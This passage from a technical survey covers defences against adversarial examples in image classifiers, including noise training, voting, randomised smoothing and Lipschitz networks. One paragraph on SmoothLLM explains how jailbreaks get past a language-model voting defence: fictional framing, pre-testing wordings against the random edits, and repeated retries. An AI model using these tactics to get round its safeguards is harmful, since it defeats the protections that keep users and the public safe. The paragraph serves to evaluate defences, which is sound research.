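| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that uses a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
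| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more random draws, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image from this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

CrossMax made the gradients hard to follow, so Zhang and colleagues built adversarial examples against a version of the defence that used averaging instead of CrossMax, then tested them on the real defence. This worked better than attacking CrossMax directly. The starting accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62%, lower than the original 72%, because they used the public training code and the larger models behind the best published results were not available.

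Those are corrected figures. The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported accuracy near zero because of a bug. Its attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes finding the error when an attempt to reproduce the attack gave inconsistent results. The change to the image was within 8/255 after the first round, reached 15.8/255 after the second, and could grow to 160/255. The re-evaluation team acknowledged the mistake and released a corrected version in February 2025. Its new attack saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program tests them.

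In a preliminary test, Fort also ran an attack that stayed within the budget against a stronger model, which used all 54 layers of its network. The model kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the 14% in the corrected re-evaluation, since the models and attacks were different. Both results are far below the original 48%.

Fort also objected that some successful attacks may change what people see as well. Fort showed a lecture audience two altered images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain, along with a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience agreed with the model. If this happened often, robust accuracy at 8/255 would count some reasonable answers as errors. But two images and a restricted list of answers are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes looked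 like the new class.

The critics still consider the multi-resolution method useful for visualising what networks have learned, for generating and editing images with CLIP (a model that matches images with text), and for building adversarial examples that transfer to large commercial models. They also conclude that gradients that look meaningful to people are not reliable evidence of robustness.

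### Recent voting schemes and language models

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) uses voting to protect models that keep learning after deployment. These models update themselves on each batch of unlabelled images, so an adversarial example can damage later answers as well as the current one. The paper's method, SAFER, makes several randomly altered copies of each image, all with some blurring or similar smoothing. It measures how well the network's internal features for each version agree with those for the others, discards the version that agrees least, and weights the rest by their agreement.

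The method relies on the smoothing to weaken the adversarial change in every copy, so that the original is the outlier. That is a reasonable assumption for the attacks Koziak and Guo tested, which they prepared in advance on a substitute model. In those tests, SAFER made several existing methods more robust, and weighting by agreement worked better than a plain average. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could use EOT to search for a change that survives it. The copies might then agree on the wrong answer, and the method would give them more weight for agreeing.

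SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses voting to defend language models against jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the model's responses. If most of the responses refuse the request, the system returns one of the refusals. The method suits attacks that append a string of odd characters found by computer search, because such strings often stop working after a few random edits.

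The arithmetic is the same as for images. A jailbreak that survives the random edits in 20% of copies wins a majority vote over eleven copies about 1% of the time. A wording that survives in 60% of copies wins about 75% of the time. A jailbreak that relies on its meaning, such as a request framed as fiction, may remain readable despite the typing errors, and an attacker can test candidate wordings under the same random edits before sending one. Retrying also works, as with images. At the 20% survival rate, an attacker who sends the same prompt a hundred times has about a 69% chance of winning at least one vote.

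## Training with random noise

A defender can also use randomness during training. Each time the program uses an image, it adds a newly drawn random number to each pixel and keeps the label. The numbers usually come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which gives Gaussian noise. Engineers did this long before adversarial attacks were a concern, because varying the pixel values makes it harder for a network to memorise individual images and often improves its accuracy on new ones.

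Noise training makes networks more resistant to random disturbance, but it protects them much less against an attacker. A short calculation explains most of the difference.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Close to an image x, a Taylor expansion gives the loss after a small change ξ:

J(x + ξ) ≈ J(x) + ξ·∇ₓJ + ½ ξᵀHξ.

The middle term is the slope of the loss along ξ. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Noise training minimises the average of this expression over random ξ. The noise on each pixel averages to zero, so the slope term does too. In the last term, the noise on each pixel, squared, averages to σ², and the products of noise on different pixels average to zero. This leaves

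E[J(x + ξ)] ≈ J(x) + (σ²/2)·tr H,

where tr H is the sum of the second derivatives for the individual pixels.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε doesn't average anything. The attacker picks the sign of each pixel's change to match the gradient, as in FGSM, and reaches

max J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁,

where ‖∇ₓJ‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's elements. The slope, which cancels out for noise, is the attacker's main tool. The two terms also shrink at different rates. Halving σ cuts the noise penalty to a quarter, while halving ε only halves the attacker's gain, so for small changes the slope matters most.

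For logistic regression, the worst-case perturbation can be computed exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training against it amounts to subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from the margin by which the model gets each image right, whereas random noise leaves the average margin unchanged.

Noise training does still reduce gradients to some extent. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the penalty for a squared-error loss, ½(y − t)², where y is the network's output and t is its target. The penalty then has two parts:

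(σ²/2) Σᵢ [(∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t)·∂²y/∂xᵢ²].

With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the best output for each input is the average target, so y − t averages to roughly zero and the second part vanishes. The first part penalises the squared gradient of the output, which is a standard way to make a function smoother. Bishop found a similar result for cross-entropy. A defender wants smaller gradients, so the strength of this penalty matters.

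### The gap between random and chosen changes

Suppose a linear unit has n weights, all of size m. Adding random noise of +ε or −ε to each pixel changes the output by a sum of n terms, each of size ε·m with a random sign. Most of these terms cancel, so the output typically moves by ε·m·√n. An attacker chooses the signs so that nothing cancels, which moves the output by ε·m·n. The attacker's change is √n times larger than the typical change from random noise, and this factor grows with the size of the image.

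| Image | Input values (n) | Attacker's advantage (√n) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 55 |
| Colour photograph, 224 pixels square | 150,528 | 388 |

For an MNIST unit with weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.25, noise moves the output by about 0.35 and the attacker moves it by 9.8. The chance that a random draw moves the output at least half as far as the attacker does, in the same direction, is below 1 in 10⁴². The gap is wider under a squared-error loss. If the output was exactly right to begin with, the noise adds about 0.06 to the loss on average and the attacker adds 48, which is n times as much.

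*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a similar result for L2 distance that also covers non-linear classifiers, provided the boundaries between classes are nearly flat. A random direction in n dimensions has only about 1/√n of its length along the shortest path to the boundary. Random noise must therefore be about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the classifier's answer.

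Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can search only k randomly chosen directions out of n. This attacker needs a change √(n/k) times the minimum, which is only ten times the minimum when k is 1% of n. They checked the formula on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with k between a quarter and a hundredth of n. The average change needed was within 10% of the prediction in every case. This suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat close to the images, and that a change can be mostly random and still be dangerous.

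Szegedy and colleagues' result on noisy digits is consistent with this. Their classifier still got 51% of the barely readable digits right, although the noise had a standard deviation of 1 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. The adversarial changes that always succeeded were much smaller, at about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square). On two other small networks, noise of 0.3 caused error rates of only 4% to 5%, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 fooled them on every image.

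### The 2014 control experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues used noise training as a control for adversarial training, to test whether a network benefits from adversarial examples in particular or from any disturbance of the same size. They trained one maxout network on MNIST digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε. They then attacked both with FGSM.

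| Training | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random +ε or −ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise up to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The paper gives one figure for each kind of noise, so the small differences among the first three rows may be due to chance, but the drop to 17.9% is far too large for that.

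Random ±ε noise could produce the FGSM change, but that is only one of 2⁷⁸⁴ possible patterns, or about 10²³⁶. About half of them lower the loss, so the network learns little from them. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a search among the noisy images for the ones that are hardest to classify correctly.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

The √n gap also means that a network that makes even occasional errors in moderate noise must have other errors very close to the original image, because noise has to be so much larger than an attack to cause an error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to make the best case for taking noise seriously.

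Suppose the boundary near an image is a flat plane at L2 distance d, and everything beyond it is an error. Gaussian noise moves the image a total distance of about σ√n, but nearly all of that movement runs parallel to the plane. The movement towards the plane is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, and an error occurs when that number exceeds d. If μ is the error rate in noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then μ = Φ(−d/σ), or

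d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is at distance 5.54, 24 times as far away.

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. The results for most images lay close to the predicted line, including those for networks trained on noise. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as the networks' errors in noise would suggest, so explaining them doesn't require any strange property of the boundary.

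The relationship is approximate and can be far off for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle", which predicts such an error at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. But when PGD could aim for any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality supports part of this argument. It implies that if any classifier has an error rate μ below one half in Gaussian noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this bound allows. But the bound applies to the noisy copies and doesn't determine how far the clean image is from an error. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed furthest from the line, with errors farther away than its performance in noise predicted.

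Because the two problems are so closely linked, reducing errors in noise also pushes adversarial examples away, but only slowly. By the same formula, at σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only increases the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the data, which gave each network about 200 noisy copies of each image. An error that occurs once in a million draws would almost never appear among them.

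### What noise training gains

In Ford and colleagues' tests, noise training moderately improved robustness to small adversarial changes, though less than adversarial training did. Adversarial training also did more to increase the distance to the nearest error, but noise training did more to increase the noise a network could tolerate.

Networks trained with random noise still make errors on test images with the same kind of noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. With σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images still had an error rate under noise of at least one in a thousand. If the decision boundary is flat, each of those images has an error within an L2 distance of 0.31. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, alters each input value by less than one and a half brightness steps.

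Training with noise that helps against one disturbance can also reduce accuracy under another. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark of common corruptions, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, training with noise of up to σ = 0.1 raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2%, but reduced accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 19.4%. Training with noise of up to σ = 0.4 lowered the average to 74.7%.

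Ford and colleagues also proposed accuracy in noise as a check on other defences. They tested several that were already known to hide gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check can also reject a defence that works against small changes. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small L-infinity changes but was only 78.2% accurate in noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but makes the network far from linear.

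### Noise inside the network

Several defences add noise to a network's internal values as well as to the image, during both training and classification. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* puts a layer of Gaussian noise before every convolution, with σ = 0.2 at the input and 0.1 elsewhere, and averages the predictions over several runs. The network has to be trained with this noise, because adding it only after ordinary training reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to about 20%.

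The paper derives the same (σ²/2)·tr H penalty as above and presents it as a limit on how fast the loss can change. That step assumes the loss is convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. Real networks' losses are not convex, so upward and downward curvature can cancel in the trace, and a small trace doesn't rule out a steep direction.

The measured gains were still large. When the changes had an average L2 length of 0.21, an attack adapted to the noise succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with more than 99% against an unprotected network. Changing every input value by about one brightness step gives the same length, so the test covers only very small changes.

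*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) retested the method. Averaging the gradient over ten draws of the noise, as in EOT, lowered the network's accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws had little effect. Part of the apparent robustness therefore came from noise in the gradients, but much of it remained under this attack. The noisy network did better than an adversarially trained one against one kind of attack, but worse against PGD.

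Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose the amount of noise. They replaced each weight v in a layer with

v + α·η,

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights, and α is a number that the network learns for that layer. Under ordinary training, α fell from its starting value of 0.25 to below 0.01 in every layer. Noise usually raises the average loss, so a procedure that lowers the average loss gets rid of it. The resulting network had 92.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under PGD.

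When Rakin and colleagues combined the method with adversarial training, several early layers kept substantial noise. They reported 45.9% accuracy under PGD, 6.8 percentage points higher than with adversarial training alone. The defence also showed none of the five signs of a faulty test that Athalye and colleagues listed.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that the gain came mainly from the attack's poor gradient estimates. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned a transformer, DeiT-S, on all 1,000. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255. Networks without noise give the same gradient every time, so attacks on them don't need EOT.

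| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 78.1% | 50.9% | not needed |
| ResNet-50, with weight noise added | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 65.0% | 27.2% | not needed |
| DeiT-S, with weight noise added | 68.8% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Under PGD with EOT, every version of the noise tested was worse than no noise. One possible reason is that the noise also disrupted the attacks used during training, so the network trained on weaker adversarial examples. This would also be consistent with its higher clean accuracy.

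Dziedzic and Krishnan had reached a more favourable conclusion about combining noise with adversarial training, although they too used EOT. They added noise mainly to the network's internal values, which tolerate more of it than weights do, and worked with smaller images. But Popovic and colleagues also tried adding noise to the internal values, and it didn't help there either.

### Noise in work from 2025 and 2026

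Some recent tests still let the defender act after the attack is finished. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness (2025)* trains networks with Gaussian noise, generates adversarial examples with four standard attacks, and then adds noise to those examples before classifying them. The added noise is meant to disrupt the attacker's carefully calculated changes.

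Dziedzic and Krishnan had already shown how much such a test depends on whether the attacker expects a defence. Adding Gaussian noise to finished adversarial examples brought a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy back to about 85% when the attacker expected no defence. When the attacker had prepared for a different kind of noise, accuracy was only 23.8%, so an attacker doesn't need to know exactly which noise the defender uses. A single noisy copy also lacks the provable guarantee that voting over many noisy copies can give.

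*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness (2026)* adds noise inside the network that follows the pattern in which the units' responses vary together when the input changes. Combining this correlated noise with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 on the training images worked better than either method alone, particularly against strong attacks. Measuring the pattern with randomly noisy images gave about as much robustness as measuring it with adversarial ones. Noise drawn independently for each unit worked best against the weakest attacks, and correlated noise worked best against stronger ones. Given Popovic and colleagues' results, such gains are convincing only if they persist when the attack averages over enough draws of the noise.

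Noise training also remains useful for its original purpose. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) alternate between clean and noisy images during training and scale the noisy updates so that switching doesn't destabilise training. They report better accuracy on clean images, noisy images and images unlike the training data, with almost no extra computation. Like the Taylor expansion, their analysis shows that Gaussian noise penalises curvature. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully black or white, acts more like a penalty on the gradient. In their experiments, salt-and-pepper noise made convolutional networks rely less on small local details, while Gaussian noise made attention-based networks less likely to pick up misleading large-scale patterns.

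## Provable guarantees from noise and voting combined

Noise training alone does little against an attacker, and an attacker can defeat a vote over random views by finding one change that works on most of them. Randomised smoothing combines noise training with voting. A network trained with Gaussian noise classifies many noisy copies of an image, and the system returns the majority answer. The vote count can then be used to prove that no change below a certain L2 length can alter that answer.

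The proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Zhang and colleagues attacked a defence that votes over noisy copies but has no such proof, and reduced its accuracy to 11%. But they count smoothing as one of three established approaches to robustness, along with adversarial training and methods that compute a provable bound for the network itself.

### The first version

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed their proof from research on databases. A computation is differentially private if altering one person's record barely changes the probability of any result, which requires some randomness. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

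Let Aₖ(x) be the score, between 0 and 1, that a network with built-in random noise gives to class k. With enough noise, every permitted change from x to x′ satisfies

E[Aₖ(x)] ≤ eᵃ·E[Aₖ(x′)] + b,

where a and b can be smaller when there is more noise. The same bound holds with x and x′ swapped, so each class's average score can rise or fall only so far. If the top class leads by more than that, no permitted change can overturn it.

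Their system, PixelDP, estimated the average scores from repeated noisy predictions and was the first certified defence to work on a large ImageNet network. Its bound was loose, so the classifier was always more robust than the bound showed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) replaced this with an exact bound.

### The procedure and the theorem

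Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let ξ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ξ) = c).

No one can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Train f on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, keeping the usual labels.
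2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the new image and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
4. From that count, calculate a number p that is below the candidate's true probability with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, return the candidate and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The third step needs fresh copies because a class chosen for winning one sample tends to look more popular in that sample than it really is. The certified radius is

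R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The theorem states that if f gives the candidate class to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, then g(x + δ) is the same class for every change δ with an L2 length below R.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate class. The lower bound p is then 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

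Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that the guarantee concerns only stability, so a system that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from the small chance of a sampling error, certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, so a better attack cannot push robust accuracy below it.

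### Why the theorem holds for any base classifier

Suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The noisy copies of the original and altered images form two clouds of the same shape, with centres ‖δ‖ apart. The defender knows only that f gives the candidate class to at least a share p of the first cloud. The proof uses the worst classifier that fits this description, which is the one that gives the candidate class to as little of the second cloud as possible.

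That classifier spends its share p on the points that are most typical of the first cloud compared with the second. For two Gaussian clouds, this comparison depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The chosen points therefore fill one side of a flat plane at right angles to δ, and the plane is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other classifier does worse. After the attack, the candidate's share of the votes is still at least

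Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half whenever ‖δ‖ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves the candidate with at least 90.8% of the votes, and a change of length 1 leaves it with at least 62.8%. At length 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the certificate does not cover larger changes.

Ford and colleagues had to assume a flat boundary when they used the same formula to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error. Here, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula holds for every boundary. The proof does not depend on the network's architecture, size or training.

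Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would give a different majority answer. A particular network may still withstand larger changes than its certificate guarantees. For example, they constructed an artificial classifier whose smoothed version never changes its answer, even though its certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

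### Why noise training or voting alone is not enough

The theorem's guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g, not the underlying network f. Even if f is trained on noise and classifies 99% of noisy copies correctly, it can still have an error much closer to the clean image than Ford and colleagues' formula predicts. An attacker targeting f directly needs to find only that one point. To fool g, the attacker must find an input for which f misclassifies at least half of the noisy copies, and a small pocket of errors changes only a few votes.

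Voting over crops lacks this protection because the crops of the altered image may all differ from those of the original. The network could be right about all the original crops and wrong about all the new ones. With Gaussian noise, every noisy copy of the altered image is also a possible noisy copy of the original. If δ is small compared with σ, the two sets of copies overlap heavily, so their votes cannot differ much.

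Voting over Gaussian noise still needs a base classifier that can recognise noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, a 2026 paper, compares networks trained with and without noise. It uses uniform noise and a guarantee for the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. At an L1 radius of 1 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 59.4% with noise training. Without it, accuracy was 10.4%, about the same as random guessing.

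Smoothing also does not make every kind of model more robust. Cohen and colleagues showed that for a linear classifier with two classes, the smoothed classifier g always gives the same answer as the original classifier f, and the certified radius equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary. A linear model that distinguishes 3s from 7s would therefore be just as easy to fool after smoothing.

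### How much an L2 radius covers

Within an L2 radius of 1, an attacker can change one input value by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. If the attacker changes all n input values equally, a guarantee of radius R covers changes of up to R/√n per value.

| | CIFAR-10 photograph | Colour photograph, 224 pixels square |
|---|---|---|
| Change to every value guaranteed by R = 1.16 | 5.4/255 | 0.76/255 |
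| L2 radius needed to cover 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |

On the larger photograph, the certificate doesn't cover changing every value by one brightness step. Certifying changes of up to 8/255 per value on that photograph with 100,000 votes would require σ of at least 3.2, on pixels that range from 0 to 1, even if every vote agreed.

Changing the type of noise does not solve this. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise giving an L-infinity guarantee for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε√n on almost every pixel. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reached a similar result for noise drawn independently for each pixel and concluded that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice as images grow. In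 October 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* still described converting L2 guarantees as a way to reach the best certified L-infinity results.

Blum and colleagues expect the required noise eventually to drown out the useful information in an image, but this may be too pessimistic for ordinary photographs, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Cohen and colleagues showed that when an image's width and height double, the defender can double σ, average each block of four pixels, and get the same vote with twice the certified radius. Since √n also doubles, the guarantee for each pixel stays the same. However, the averaging leaves the classifier with no more detail than the smaller image has.

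For the L2 norm, a related limit caps the certified radius under Gaussian noise at roughly 5σ for an image of any size. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives this limit as an upper bound that contains the factor 1/√n, and describes the radius as shrinking when images get larger. But the bound also contains the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√n for Gaussian noise, so the dependence on n cancels. The radius shrinks only if the defender has to reduce σ.

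The proof covers only changes that are small in the stated norm. Slightly rotating a photograph or putting a sticker on a road sign can change many pixels by large amounts, so neither attack is likely to fall within the radius. Other noise distributions suit other norms, such as Laplace noise for L1, but their guarantees are limited in the same way.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

A larger σ increases the radius that a given vote share certifies but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, training a separate network for each noise level.

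| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at L2 0.25 | Certified at L2 0.5 | Certified at L2 1.0 | Certified at L2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Because of the √n gap between random and chosen changes, the base classifier has to recognise very noisy images for the smoothed classifier to resist much smaller changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise is about 24 times as long as the certified radius in the example.

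The zeros in the table come from the limited number of votes. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the highest lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). With 100,000 votes, this limits the radius to 3.8σ. Certifying 4σ would take about 220,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ about 24 million.

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 such photographs at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A system that gives only an answer, without a certified radius, can use far fewer votes. With 100 votes at σ = 0.25, the ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds per image, answered 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%.

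An attacker can also try to make the smoothed classifier abstain. A change just inside the certified radius can leave the top two classes almost tied. With unlimited votes, the classifier would still give the same answer, but with a limited number, the leading class would no longer be clear and the classifier would often abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin.

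Two methods from 2026 reduce the computation needed for certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a locally linear version of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then uses a separate set of images to calibrate the predicted radii. Such calibration generally assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not need.

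### How certified accuracy has risen

Because the theorem applies to any base classifier, most of the progress has come from finding classifiers that are more accurate on noisy images. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used adversarial training in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. For each training image, they searched for a small change that fooled the smoothed classifier, then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the changed image.

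Their attack lowered the average probability that the noisy copies gave to the true class. An earlier, ineffective attack had instead raised the average of the copies' separate losses. The same distinction mattered for attacks on Bayesian networks. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier produced noticeably worse certificates. A poor attack during training can't make the final certificates false, because the voting procedure certifies the finished network regardless of how it was trained.

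Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided training a special classifier. They removed the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. The two models together act as the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. Diffusion models used as filters without voting have no comparable guarantee.

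Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model for only one step on each copy. Running all the steps gave sharper images but added details that sometimes belonged to another class. Training on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the classifier was 72.3% accurate on images denoised by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1% for a denoiser trained only on that noise level.

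The table compares certified accuracy at several L2 radii. The PixelDP figures come from Carlini and colleagues' comparison of published results.

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2018 | 16% | not reported | 2% | not reported |
| Smoothing with noise training, 2019 | 49% | 12% | 43% | 22% |
| Smoothing with adversarial training, 2019 | 56% | 20% | 58% | 38% |
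| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 71.1% | 13.1% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

The 2022 method's lead comes partly from using classifiers pretrained on more images. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network trained without the extra images and fine-tuned on denoised images still reached 63.8% at radius 0.5. The diffusion denoiser helped most at small radii. Large radii require so much noise that even one denoising step can add features of the wrong class.

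Salman and colleagues' results also show that the accuracy smoothing can certify is far below what other defences have measured on the usual L-infinity benchmark. Their CIFAR-10 system certified 24% accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.75, just enough to cover a change of 8/255 to every pixel. The best adversarially trained network in 2024 kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same 8/255 limit. That network is newer, and a better attack could lower its figure, but the gap is large.

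Later work has further improved the denoiser, so the 2022 figures may understate what smoothing can now certify. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the method to many denoising steps that adapt to the image, and again uses differential privacy to keep the guarantee valid.

The main alternative to smoothing for L2 guarantees is the Lipschitz network, whose layers limit how much a change to the input can grow. If the whole network never increases the L2 distance between two inputs, the certified radius is the gap between the top two class scores divided by √2. Calculating this radius takes one run of the network, and the guarantee has no sampling error.

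Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. On ImageNet, they certified 41.2% accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4% at radius 1. The 2022 smoothing system had certified 54.3% at radius 1, though with extra training data. On CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images added, the best LipNeXt model certified 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. The 2022 smoothing system certified more than the latter, 65.5%, even at the larger radius of 0.5.

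Lipschitz certificates are clearly faster to compute than smoothing certificates. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared the two on the same network, which labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to certify more than the Lipschitz bound did, which made it about 2,000 times slower per image.

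## Classifying with a model of how images are distributed

The last of the four early remedies changes what the network learns. An ordinary classifier is discriminative, which means that it learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given an image x, and ignores how probable the image itself is. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the distribution of images within each class, and then applies Bayes' rule:

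p(y|x) = p(x|y)·p(y) / p(x).

Here p(y) is how common class y is, and p(x) is the sum of p(x|y)·p(y) over all classes. If the classes are equally common, the classifier picks the one under which the image is most probable.

An ordinary network can confidently classify random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a maxout network, trained on MNIST, on 10,000 images of random noise. For 98.35% of them, it gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A generative classifier could assign such an image a low probability under every class. Many researchers expected this to work for adversarial examples too. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, call this the "off-manifold" conjecture. It holds that adversarial changes push an image out of the region that real images occupy, so a good model of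 that region should detect them.

### The first test

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that learns by predicting some parts of an image and its label from the other parts. They chose it because it classifies digits well by itself and has a usable gradient. Other generative models either lacked such a gradient or needed an ordinary classifier on top, which might have been the only part a successful attack fooled.

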